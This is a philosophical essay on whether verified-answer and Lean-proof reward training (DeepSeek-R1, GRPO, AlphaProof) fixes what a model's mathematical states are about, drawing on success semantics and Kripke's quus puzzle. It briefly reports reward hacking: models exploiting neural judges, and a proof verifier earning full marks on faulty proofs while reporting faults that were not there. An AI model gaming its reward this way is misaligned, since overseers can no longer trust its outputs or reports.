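# Can verified mathematical answers give an AI's mathematical beliefs their truth conditions?

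## The question, and how models are rewarded for correct mathematics

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Developers train them largely by verified reward, in which a program checks the final answer or formal proof and training then raises the probability of outputs that passed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully with the method, after which the rest of the industry adopted it. Mathematics suits the method because a program can compare two numbers or check a formal proof without human judgment. The method also bears on the old philosophical question of what makes a state inside a person or a machine about one thing rather than another, and true or false of it.

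A model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and writes 408. A program finds 408 in its answer key and issues a reward. Some pattern of activity inside the network led the model to write 408 rather than 406, and there are two candidates for what this state is about. On the fact reading, the state is about the numbers, and it is true if 17 times 24 is 408. On the checker reading, it is about the check, and it is true if the checker (the key together with the program that consults it) will accept "408". Both conditions hold here, and they hold together wherever the key is right, so we could not tell which reading is correct from rewards of this kind, however many there were.

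### Content, truth conditions and error

The content of a state is what it is about and what it represents as being so. The belief that the shop closes at six is about the shop and represents it as closing at six. A belief's truth condition is how things must be for the belief to be true, so in this case the shop must close at six.

A state has content only if it can be wrong. Ordinarily, a fuel gauge's needle at half is right only if the tank is half full, and this standard doesn't depend on what the needle happens to do. Suppose instead that the needle at half stood for whatever amount of fuel the tank held at the time. A needle stuck at half over an empty tank would then stand for "empty" and be correct. No reading could be mistaken, so no reading would rule anything out, and the gauge would carry no information about the tank.

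The gauge gets its standard from the people who built it to measure fuel. Training is the natural place to look for a standard for a model's state, since the reward sorts outputs into passes and failures. Looking there also fits success semantics, the theory that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it fulfil the desires behind them. But a failure in training could be either getting the product wrong or having the answer rejected, and these differ if the answer key has a misprint. Deciding which one counts as the state's error therefore already decides between the fact reading and the checker reading.

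"Belief" here means any state that plays the guiding role, whether or not the system has a mind. A person's belief about closing time guides when they leave the house. A model's state plays that role if it makes the model write 408, carry 408 into the next line of a longer calculation, and recheck its working when it gets 406 instead. Researchers can test for this by intervening on a network's internal activity to see what changes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) distinguishes this from decoding information from the activity, which shows only that the information is present. In one experiment it cites, researchers erased the information about whether a noun is singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing the matching verb. That is evidence of a guiding role, but it leaves open what the state is about, because a state that guides the output is compatible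 with both the fact reading and the checker reading.

It would be a mistake to infer the checker reading, on which the resulting states concern only acceptance, merely from the premise that training rewards only acceptance. Millière and Buckner describe a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that language models do nothing but predict words on the grounds that developers first train them to predict the next word. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. The fact reading doesn't follow either, since a model might have learned about nothing except its checker, so we still have to look at how the training goes.

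### Rewarding final answers

The best-documented example of answer-based training is the Chinese company DeepSeek's method, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a base model that had already learned from a large body of text and trained it into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, adjusting the model according to rewards without giving it worked solutions to imitate.

For mathematics, DeepSeek collected about 26,000 questions from exams and from contests up to Olympiad level, each with a number, expression or equation as its reference answer. It left out problems that ask for a proof, because proofs are hard to check automatically. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A template asked it to reason first and then give its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could extract the answer and compare it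 with the reference, ignoring everything before it. A match earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The model also received a separate reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

The rewards then have to change the model. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If *r* is the reward of an attempt, its "advantage" *A* is

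*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408. Ignoring the formatting reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. To keep the update from overshooting, the algorithm stops rewarding further change once an output's probability has moved past a set ratio to its old value, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. If all 16 attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A modern model would very likely get 17 × 24 right every time, so the state behind its "408" probably comes more from the text it learned from earlier than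 from any reward. Any account of where that state gets its content has to allow for both sources.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lambert reports that gains from this kind of training carry over to questions the models have never seen. A model that had only memorised its answer keys would not improve on those questions, so the training must teach something more general. That could be skill at mathematics or skill at producing what this type of checker accepts, and if the answer key is correct, both affect the score in the same way.

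The final R1 model went through further stages, including one that used rewards from a neural network trained to predict which answers people would find helpful. DeepSeek kept to fixed rules for mathematics, reasoning that a model under heavy training learns to exploit a neural judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", recalls that the method was nearly called "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". The team changed the name because in some domains, such as programming, a checking function can pass many different solutions and there is no single true answer. The rejected name would have implied that the reward tracks the truth.

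Comparison with a key also has practical weaknesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "simple but brittle", since a model may solve the problem but miss the reward because of how it wrote the answer. Newer systems therefore tend to combine extraction and exact matching with symbolic simplification, so that 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same answer.

A deeper weakness is that the check doesn't cover the working. As Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces a bad step on the way to a right answer along with the good ones. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often produce invalid proofs and then judge invalid proofs to be valid. They instead trained a second model, a verifier also developed at DeepSeek, to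 read a whole proof in ordinary mathematical prose and score it 1, 0.5 or 0, with scores from human experts as the initial standard. They then trained the proof-writing model on the verifier's scores.

The verifier was at first rewarded only for matching the experts' score, so it could earn full marks on a faulty proof while reporting faults that the proof did not contain. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and human experts confirmed the solutions. This is a strong result, but the checker is a trained model, which DeepSeek had avoided using to judge R1's mathematics.

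### Rewarding formal proofs

Proof-based training takes a different way out: it has the model write in a language in which a program can check every step. The program is a proof assistant, software in which people write statements and proofs formally and have them checked mechanically. The one that matters most here is Lean. This is a complete Lean proof, adapted from an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

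```
theorem swap_sides (m n : Nat) (k : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact k.symm
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim, and `swap_sides` is an arbitrary name for it. `(m n : Nat)` introduces two natural numbers, and `(k : m = n)` is an assumption, labelled `k`, that they are equal. The claim itself, `n = m`, comes after the next colon, and `:= by` marks the start of the proof. In the second line, `k.symm` is the assumption with its two sides swapped, and `exact` is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. Here it completes the proof, because `k.symm` is exactly the claim. The product from the opening example, `17 * 24 = 408`, is easier to prove. It needs only the tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works because both sides compute to the same number.

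Lean uses the tactics to build a proof term, which spells out every step. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks a proof much as many programming languages check that text isn't used where a number belongs. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, does this check and accepts or rejects the term. Tactics can have bugs and a language model can propose nonsense, but a proof counts only if the kernel accepts its term. As long as Lean's rules are consistent and the kernel works correctly, it will not accept any proof of `17 * 24 = 406`, so acceptance is good evidence that a statement is true. Rejection shows only that the particular proof fails, and some true statements have no proof in Lean.

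Kim and Yun define the usual reward as 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it doesn't. Because Lean also records which tactic failed, a reward can give partial credit. Their method gives separate credit to the tactics before the first error in a failed proof and penalises everything from the error onwards. The benefit was modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one of their models improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a standard set of formalised competition problems, but did not improve on the harder ProofNet.

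AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system trained by proof checking. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) first described it, and the full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Training needs many formal statements, and people have written few, so the team adapted a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary prose into Lean. One problem can yield many formal versions, and Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) puts the total at 80 million statements. AlphaProof learns using AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. For each statement, it searches through possible proof steps for a proof or a disproof. When Lean verifies one, the result is used to train the language model that guides the search, so AlphaProof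 can then take on harder statements.

At the 2024 IMO, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some of the solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During those days, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself.

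R1's answer key must already contain the answer, so somebody must have solved the problem first. AlphaProof's kernel needs only the statement and a candidate proof, so it can verify a proof of something no human knows. A bad translation of a problem into formal language does little harm to the training, because the garbled statement is still a definite formal claim, and AlphaProof can earn its reward by refuting it. But the reward is then for settling that claim rather than the original problem, so if the rewarded state is about mathematics at all, it is about different mathematics from the exam problem.

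Both methods were in wide use in late 2026. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents the R1 recipe, which uses a simple solution checker instead of a learned reward model, as fundamental to training powerful reasoning models. For formal proofs, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail signal on the completed proof as typical. Results have moved well past AlphaProof's silver medal. On the 2025 Putnam, a hard American undergraduate competition, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits one Lean-based system with 11 of the 12 problems and two others with all 12. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave general-purpose models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a $50 budget for each, and counted a conjecture as resolved only if a proof or refutation passed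 verification. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, against 9% reported for AlphaProof Nexus, a later system from Google DeepMind. These figures measure what the models can do with a proof checker available, and they don't show how much such checkers were used in training. In September 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript on finite-time blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) lists a Lean formalization among the company's accompanying releases.

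## How a success theory assigns truth conditions to a mathematical belief

Success semantics, which ties a belief's truth to the success of actions based on it, began as a theory about people and animals. Its inventor did not intend it for arithmetic, so it needs some adapting before it applies to the state that produces a model's answer "408".

### From Ramsey's chicken to a general theory

The idea comes from Frank Ramsey's contribution to the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey imagined a chicken that refuses to eat a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. An observer might say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it leaves them alone. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is tied to poison because leaving the caterpillars alone is useful exactly when they are poisonous. More generally,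 if some actions are useful exactly when a condition *p* holds, those actions might count as a belief that *p*, and the belief is true if *p*.

The proposal allows for false beliefs, as any account of content must. Suppose a chicken fell ill by coincidence after eating harmless caterpillars and now refuses them. The caterpillars are good food, so its refusal is useless and its belief is false. We can reach this verdict without examining the chicken's internal states.

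Ramsey then left the chicken example, saying that he preferred to discuss beliefs expressed in words or other symbols, which include the belief that 17 × 24 = 408. Following Wittgenstein, he also held that the propositions of pure mathematics are tautologies, like "it is raining or it isn't". He thought that a tautology expresses no attitude of belief because it excludes no possibility.

J. T. Whyte dropped these limits. His 1990 principle, quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), covers every belief: a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it causes in combination with any desire will fulfil that desire. Two people might both believe that the shop closes at six. One wants milk and sets out at half past five, while the other wants to push a letter of complaint under the door unseen and goes at seven. Both get what they want if the shop does close at six. As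 Dokic and Engel (2004) explain in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, the truth condition is whatever stays the same in the world across all the goals that the belief might serve. They restrict the principle to full beliefs, since a person who gives rain an even chance and cancels a picnic hasn't acted on the assumption that it will rain.

Papineau defends the most developed version in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). His analysis keeps Whyte's guarantee, and he responds to several objections, including that only beliefs about means, such as "going now will get me milk", lead directly to action. The belief that a floor is 17 tiles wide does not. Papineau replies that people infer beliefs about means from other beliefs. If those other beliefs are true and the inference is valid, the belief about means is true too and the action succeeds. So the floor belief gets its truth condition from the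 actions it leads to through such inferences.

### Many beliefs at once

A tiler wants to cover a floor with whole tiles and have none left over. The tiler believes that the floor is 17 tiles by 24, believes that 17 × 24 = 408, and orders 408. The tiles fit exactly.

This success doesn't establish the truth of either belief on its own. If the floor had been 17 by 25, it would have needed 425 tiles, and the order would have been 17 short even though the multiplication was right. The multiplication belief guarantees success only if the floor belief is also true. Adding "provided the other beliefs are true" to the analysis would fix this, but the analysis would then use truth to explain truth.

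Papineau solves this by applying the analysis to all of an agent's beliefs together, as in solving simultaneous equations. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 doesn't determine *x* by itself, but with *x* − *y* = 4 as well, *x* must be 7. The unknowns are the truth conditions of the beliefs, and each action supplies an equation requiring that the action succeed if the beliefs behind it are true. The same belief combines with different beliefs in many actions, and Nanay describes its truth condition as what it contributes to success each time.

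Suppose the tiler also does some other jobs:

| Action | Beliefs behind it | It succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Orders 408 tiles for the floor | The floor is 17 by 24; 17 × 24 = 408 | 408 tiles cover the floor |
| Cuts edging to the length of 17 tiles and of 24 | The floor is 17 by 24 | The floor is 17 by 24 |
| Bills a customer for 408 tiles | There are 17 crates of 24; 17 × 24 = 408 | The crates hold 408 tiles |
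| Writes 17 crate labels, each for 24 tiles | There are 17 crates of 24 | There are 17 crates of 24 |

The edging job fixes the truth condition of the floor belief, and the labels fix that of the crate belief. The multiplication belief must then provide the step from "the floor is 17 by 24" to "408 tiles cover it", and from "there are 17 crates of 24" to "they hold 408 tiles". The obvious candidate for both is that 17 twenty-fours make 408, which is the ordinary reading of the belief and did not have to be assumed at the start.

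The method also handles lucky mistakes. Another tiler believes that the same floor is 17 by 25 and that 17 × 25 = 408. This tiler also orders 408 tiles, which fit because the two errors cancel. Papineau doesn't have to call either belief true, because a truth condition must guarantee success whenever someone acts on a belief of that type. On a floor that really is 17 by 25, the false multiplication belief would leave the tiler short of tiles.

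Papineau further refines the theory by starting from the concepts that make up beliefs. Otherwise, since standing truths all hold at the same times, "snow is white" might get the truth condition that grass is green. The concept 17 makes the same contribution to the floor belief, the crate belief and the multiplication, and a whole belief gets its truth condition from the contributions of its parts. A product that nobody has ever needed could therefore still have a truth condition.

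### Belief, action and success in a trained model

In a reasoning model, the internal state that leads the model to write 408 plays the role of the belief. The same state should recur when the model answers a question about a floor and a question about crates. If an unrelated pattern of activity produced "408" each time, we couldn't combine the questions to work out the truth conditions of any one state. The action is giving the final answer in the required format, or submitting a proof to Lean. Other states, such as the model's reading of the question, play the role of the tiler's belief about the floor.

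Success is harder to define. The tiler wants a covered floor, but it isn't clear that a model wants anything. The simplest suggestion is that success is reward, so that the model's action succeeds when the checker accepts the output. This is an assumption, but the theory needs some assumption about what counts as success. Papineau explains truth in terms of satisfied desires, so explaining satisfied desires in terms of true beliefs would be circular and would fix neither. If all the tiler's beliefs and desires about this floor were reinterpreted as being about the neighbour's floor, it would still be the case that if the beliefs are true, the desires get satisfied. The theory therefore needs an independent account of what the tiler wants.

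Reward is attractive because it is outside the circle: a program issues it, and a description of the program need not mention what any of the model's states are about. Reward also resembles an account of desire that Papineau connects with the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a desire is satisfied by the results that make the agent more likely to repeat what it did. This improves on the cruder idea that a desire is satisfied by whatever makes it go away. As *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out, a glass of sour milk can end hunger without encouraging anyone to drink another. GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero, reinforces behavior in almost exactly this sense.

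Papineau rejects the reinforcement account. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by walking to the corner shop, but has never come to want the walk for its own sake. In his view, reinforcement is a primitive alternative to working out what to do from one's beliefs. Creatures that can deliberate don't need every success to strengthen the habit that led to it.

GRPO has a similar gap, since it reinforces nothing when every attempt at a question is right. If reinforcement were the criterion for success, 16 correct answers out of 16 would count as no successes. Defining success as the reward itself avoids this absurd result but gives up the support that the reinforcement account provided.

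Defining success as a checker's acceptance also causes trouble after training. If someone asks a deployed model how many tiles to buy and gets the right number, the answer has served them well even though no checker was running. A defender can fairly reply that a checker would have rewarded the answer, but this makes success depend on a hypothetical check, when whether the tiles cover the floor seems a better test. And if success is acceptance, then the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees acceptance, which already favors reading the belief as being about the checker.

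Papineau's account of desire is hard to apply to an AI model. He holds that a desire is satisfied by the results that it evolved to produce. He also appeals to evolution to explain valid inference, because true beliefs guarantee success only in an agent that reasons well from them. Training could stand in for evolution, but then one has to say whether it selected the model's states for correct answers or for accepted ones, which is the original question. Dokic and Engel deny that an independent account of what satisfies desires is possible.

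Taking reward as success is therefore a stipulation. It is a sensible starting point, because reward is the only success that the training process records, but it is awkward for a theory of full beliefs. Reward changes a model most on questions where its attempts disagree, and a model that reaches 408 in 4 attempts out of 16 hardly seems to have a settled belief about the product. Perhaps the model forms a settled belief during each attempt, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

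### When a true belief goes unrewarded

Robert Brandom raised the best-known objection to the theory in 1994. Dokic and Engel quote his remark that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to the theory's guarantee of success. In their example, someone reaches for a drink without knowing that the glass is glued to the table. All of this person's beliefs may be true, because they never considered glue, but the action still fails.

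A model can fail in the same way. It may get the right product but write it outside the box, run out of time before reaching the answer, or submit a correct Lean proof that exceeds the time limit for checking. The answer key may also list 406 by mistake. In all these cases the state behind "408" can be the same one that earns a reward on other occasions, so its truth does not guarantee success.

Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. The glue makes this extra belief false, so the failure does involve a false belief. Nanay answers with a dilemma. If the extra belief is one that people need in order to act, there is no reason to think they have it, because not expecting an obstacle is different from believing that there is none, and people often act on no more than a chance of success. If it is instead defined as the belief whose truth would make success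 certain, it is trivial that true beliefs guarantee success. There is even less reason to attribute the extra belief to a model than to a person, since nothing in R1-Zero's training gave it any reason to have a state about whether the answer key contains misprints.

Dokic and Engel suggest that the extra beliefs are implicit. Someone who picks up the glass is in a position to know that it wasn't glued down, even if they never considered it. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, objects that this helps only when the action succeeds, whereas Brandom's problem is about failure. The objection seems right to me about people, and it is even clearer for a model. Although we can infer from a reward that the program managed to read the answer, a zero is not evidence enough to conclude that anything the model believed was false.

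Simon Blackburn gives up the guarantee and starts from successful actions instead. When actions that involve a certain representation succeed, and not by luck, they typically succeed partly because of something about the thing it refers to. González de Prado Salas thinks that obstacles are a problem for this account too, because success also depends on their absence. His example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking pasta based on this belief will fail if the pasta is rotten, and using the water to calibrate a thermometer will fail if the water is too salty. Comparing the two actions lets us exclude the state of the pasta and the saltiness of the water from the belief's truth condition. But very low air pressure would make both actions fail, and some shared obstacle may remain no matter how many actions we compare.

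He adds that the problem is worse for animals and young children, who can do fewer things with a belief, and it should be worse again for a model in training. A misprint in the key does little harm, because it affects one question and the same state earns rewards on others. But comparing rewarded actions can't remove a condition from the truth condition if it applies to every question. For example, every reward that R1-Zero earned for a mathematical answer required a program to extract the answer and find that it matched the key.

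One might say that true beliefs guarantee success in normal circumstances. Dokic and Engel report that John Perry made a proposal of this kind, on the grounds that nobody who reaches for a glass of water has beliefs about the strength of gravity. For a model, normal circumstances would include a program that can read the answer, enough time and a correct key. The last condition is a problem because calling a misprint abnormal assumes that the checker's purpose is to report the mathematics, and the fact reading needs an argument for that assumption. Nanay's own solution limits the theory to the states that immediately guide bodily action, which excludes arithmetic.

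The remaining claim is about probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of attempts lose their reward through bad formatting, 3% run out of time and 1% of the keys are wrong, all independently. A model that takes the product to be 408 then earns the reward about 91% of the time (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99). A model that takes it to be 406 earns it less than 1% of the time, because it succeeds only when the key has that misprint. This difference is large enough for training to use and for linking the model's state to something that makes 408 the right answer to write. But when the key lists 408, writing 408 earns the reward about 92% of the time, so these figures give no reason to take the belief's truth condition to be about the product rather than the key.

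### Whether arithmetic can matter to success

Even if every other obstacle disappeared, Papineau's analysis would apply only to beliefs whose truth could make a causal difference to whether an action succeeds. He acknowledges this and asks in what sense the truth of a moral or mathematical judgement could matter to the success of action. He says the answer depends on how such judgements work, which is disputed, and leaves the question to a later chapter that discusses fictionalism, the view that mathematics is a useful fiction.

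The tiler's case shows why he is cautious. The size of the floor plays a causal role, since in a longer room the tiles would run out before the far wall. The tiler's belief about the product also plays a causal role, because it led to the number on the order form. It is much harder to identify a causal role for the fact that 17 × 24 is 408, especially as the product could not have been anything else. Yet the simultaneous equations seemed to pick out this fact.

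The same goes for the model. The entry in the answer key helps to cause the reward, and the entry is 408 because a person or a program once worked it out. The product itself is not part of that causal chain. Whether success semantics can account for mathematical beliefs is therefore an open question. If only causes of success can be truth conditions, the state that leads the model to answer "408" either has no truth condition or has one that concerns the key.

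## Why truths that could not have been otherwise cause trouble

Even if someone found a causal role for the fact that 17 × 24 is 408, success semantics would face a second difficulty. The product could not have been anything else, whereas the truth conditions of an ordinary belief, such as one about when a shop closes, can fail to hold.

Philosophers often describe truth conditions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The belief that the shop closes at six is true in some possible worlds and false in others, and many philosophers identify its truth condition with the set of worlds in which it is true. The trouble then follows from three premises:

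1. A belief's truth condition is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true.
2. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, and a mathematical falsehood holds in none.
3. Sets with the same members are the same set.

So all true mathematical beliefs have the same truth condition, the set of all possible worlds. The belief that 17 × 24 is 408 has the same truth condition as the belief that there is no largest prime number. All false mathematical beliefs have the empty set as their truth condition, so the belief that 17 × 24 is 406 has the same content as the belief that it is 407.

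Tancredi and Sharvit's *Belief or consequences* (2022) starts from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 analysis, on which people believe whatever holds in every world compatible with all their beliefs. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so on this analysis everyone believes all of them, including those they lack the concepts to state. The paper's example of a mistaken believer is Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. No world is compatible with her answers, so every claim trivially holds in all the worlds compatible with her beliefs. On Hintikka's analysis, Mary therefore believes everything, including that *i* to the power *i* is an imaginary number, though she has never heard of imaginary numbers.

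Success semantics has the same problem. The tiler's order for 408 tiles succeeds in worlds where the floor is 17 by 24 and fails in worlds where it is 17 by 25. In no world does the order fail because 17 times 24 is some other number. Once the belief about the floor has its truth condition, the belief about multiplication rules out no further worlds. Any necessary truth, such as "there is no largest prime", therefore solves Papineau's simultaneous equations as well as "17 twenty-fours make 408", the truth condition they seemed to give the multiplication belief. His own puzzle about snow and grass is milder, because in some worlds snow is white and grass isn't green.

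Robert Stalnaker accepted both parts of this combination. In *Inquiry* (1984) he held, much as Whyte's principle does, that believing something involves a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. He also took the things people believe to be sets of possible worlds, so he had to explain how anyone could be ignorant of mathematics.

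### Contents with parts

The most direct response is to reject the first premise and hold that contents have parts. Max Cresswell and Arnim von Stechow developed a theory of this kind in 1982. On their view, the content of "17 × 24 = 408" can be an ordered list of the relation that holds when two numbers multiply to give a third, followed by the numbers 17, 24 and 408. The content of "there is no largest prime" has different parts, so the two beliefs differ even though both are true in every world.

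Tancredi and Sharvit point out that this theory allows more than one way to divide a sentence, including leaving it whole. The content of an undivided sentence is a set of worlds again, so all mathematical truths have the same content. We could forbid undivided contents, but Mary's beliefs would still be hard to report. She equated 2 + 2 with 1 + 4 and 1 + 4 with 7, so it is natural to report that she believes 2 + 2 = 7. The theory lets us swap one part of a content for another only if the two are the same in every world. Since 1 + 4 is 5, we can report that Mary believes 2 + 2 = 5, which is also natural, but not that she believes 2 + 2 = 7. If we instead interpret her numerals as she understands them, we can report that she believes 2 + 2 = 7 but not that she believes 2 + 2 = 5. Tancredi and Sharvit propose that we infer belief reports from a person's beliefs, sometimes with the help of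 our own.

Other philosophers object that contents with parts are too fine-grained, since sentences that seem to mean the same thing can have different structures. "17 × 24 = 408" and "408 = 17 × 24" may be an example.

For a trained model, the more serious gap is that listing the parts of a content doesn't explain how anything comes to have that content. Tancredi and Sharvit's other character, Hal, takes "prime" to apply to numbers that are one less than a perfect cube. He correctly calculates that 26 is 27 − 1 and announces that 26 is prime. His belief has a part corresponding to the word "prime", but that part isn't the property of being prime. Similarly, merely using the sign "×" doesn't establish that multiplication is part of the content of a model's states. That depends on how the model uses the sign.

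### Beliefs about sentences

Stalnaker kept the sets of worlds but changed what mathematical beliefs are about. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal explains Stalnaker's view with the example of Ola, who doesn't know whether 5,801 is prime. On this view, Ola doesn't know whether the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a truth. Whether it does could have been otherwise, since the marks might have meant something else, and different sentences give different contents. Soysal defends this view, which is called metalinguistic because it takes mathematical beliefs to be about language. According to Harte (2026), in *Math is about words, actually*, Soysal now holds that pure mathematics conveys only linguistic information and that the content of a mathematical sentence is that the sentence itself is true.

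The view has an obvious appeal for a system that takes in and produces text, and it lets success vary across possible worlds. If "×" had been the sign for addition, the answer key would have listed 41 for 17 × 24, and the model would have received no reward for answering "408".

But this is the wrong kind of variation. Suppose a model answers 408 in some attempts and 406 in others. Its calculation varied, while "×" meant the same thing throughout. Soysal acknowledges the worry that mathematical ignorance doesn't feel like ignorance of meaning. She thinks the worry loses its force if we accept Rudolf Carnap's view that mathematical truths follow from the rules for using mathematical words. Someone can know those rules without having worked out what follows from them, so a slip in calculation would still be a failure to find out whether a sentence expresses a truth.

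Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, raises a different objection, adapted from Alonzo Church's argument about translation. If an English speaker and a French speaker each believe that there is no largest prime, they seem to share a belief, but on the metalinguistic view their beliefs are about two different sentences. Nuffer argues that Stalnaker's attempt to get around this fails, and that the objection works against every metalinguistic account of truths that are both necessary and informative. The same problem arises for a model that writes "408" in a box and then proves `17 * 24 = 408` in Lean. We would ordinarily say that it had proved what it had just calculated, but on the metalinguistic view its beliefs are about two different sentences because the notations differ.

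The axioms raise a further problem. Suppose Ola knows that each axiom of a formal system expresses a truth and that its rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. These facts entail that every theorem expresses a truth. On the standard possible-worlds model, people know whatever their knowledge entails, so Ola knows every theorem. By the same reasoning, an AI that had learned Lean's rules would already know everything Lean could prove.

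Stalnaker answered that people have separate belief states for different purposes, and that deduction brings them together. This fits some cases, such as a person who can't think of "dreamt" during a crossword but would agree at once that it is an English word ending in "mt". But Soysal replies that Ola could write all the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper before starting on a proof. She would then have everything she needs in one place and still not know the theorem.

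Soysal's solution is that knowledge requires both the information and an algorithm that reliably produces successful behaviour on tasks involving the sentence, within limits on time and other resources. Ola can list the axioms at once but may need months to find the proof. A comparable limit for a model would be the time or length allowed for an attempt.

Her account ties each belief to its own tasks, for a reason that doesn't depend on mathematics. On Stalnaker's theory, having a belief means being disposed to act in ways that succeed if all of one's beliefs are true. This disposition is the same for every belief a person has, so the belief that there is dessert in the fridge has the same role as the belief that someone was elected president. But only the first should bear on opening the fridge. We can accept this correction without accepting that mathematics is about words, and it gives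 us reason to ask which tasks belong to a belief about multiplication.

### Varying the problem instead of the world

The natural answer is that they are multiplication problems. If we keep the mathematical facts fixed and change the question, success varies a great deal. We then assign content to the concept of multiplication, meaning whatever in the network does the same job in thousands of products. For each operation the concept might stand for, we can ask whether a model applying that operation to the right numbers would earn the reward.

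| Question | Answer in the key | If the model multiplies | If it adds | If it raises the first number to the power of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 × 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 17 × 24 | 408 | 408 | 41 | a 30-digit number |

The three operations give the same answer to the first question, but only multiplication answers all four correctly. This comparison uses only the actual answers to actual questions, so we don't need to imagine a world in which 3 × 2 is 5.

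As Papineau proposed for beliefs in general, the whole belief then gets its content from its parts. The belief that 17 × 24 is 408 is true if the operation that the multiplication concept stands for gives 408 when applied to 17 and 24. This condition still holds in every possible world, but the belief no longer has the same content as "there is no largest prime", which contains other concepts that contribute to success on other questions. The false belief that the product is 406 has its own content too, that the same operation gives 406. Cresswell and von Stechow's lists give the form of these contents, and success across many problems explains what the parts stand for.

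Papineau applies this even to beliefs that could never help anyone act, such as the belief that there are no agents, because the concept of an agent also occurs in beliefs that do guide action. But he doesn't extend the strategy to mathematics, and recommends that we accept mathematics as useful without believing it. So anyone who applies his method to multiplication has to defend the assumption that a mathematical concept contributes to success the way the concept of a floor does.

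Verified reward suits this approach better than tiling does. A tiler might need a few dozen products in a year, while R1-Zero's training involved more than 5.3 million scored attempts, though not all of them were at mathematics questions. For the same question and answer key, GRPO also compares attempts that multiplied correctly with attempts that made a mistake, which is close to an experiment on what the model's multiplication contributes to success. Other mathematical concepts also come up in a range of questions, and concepts that appear together in one problem appear separately in others.

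The approach also distinguishes calculating a product from remembering it. Soysal compares Ola, who is good at mental arithmetic, with Pars, who has memorised some products, including 197 × 49 = 9,653. Both answer this question correctly, but only Ola's ability extends to new products. A model that had stored each product separately would be like Pars, and its states would have no common component to which we could assign multiplication.

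However, reliability is always relative to a class of questions. Soysal gives the example of a person who can reliably tell that a number is composite if it ends in an even digit but has no reliable method for numbers in general. Success on one class of questions does not establish success on others, and the hardest objection starts from this point.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the objection in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

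*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. All the sums you did before this one fit both addition and quus. The sceptic challenges you to name the fact about you that makes 125 the right answer, given what you meant, and 5 a mistake. The sceptic doesn't dispute arithmetic or predict that you will say 5.

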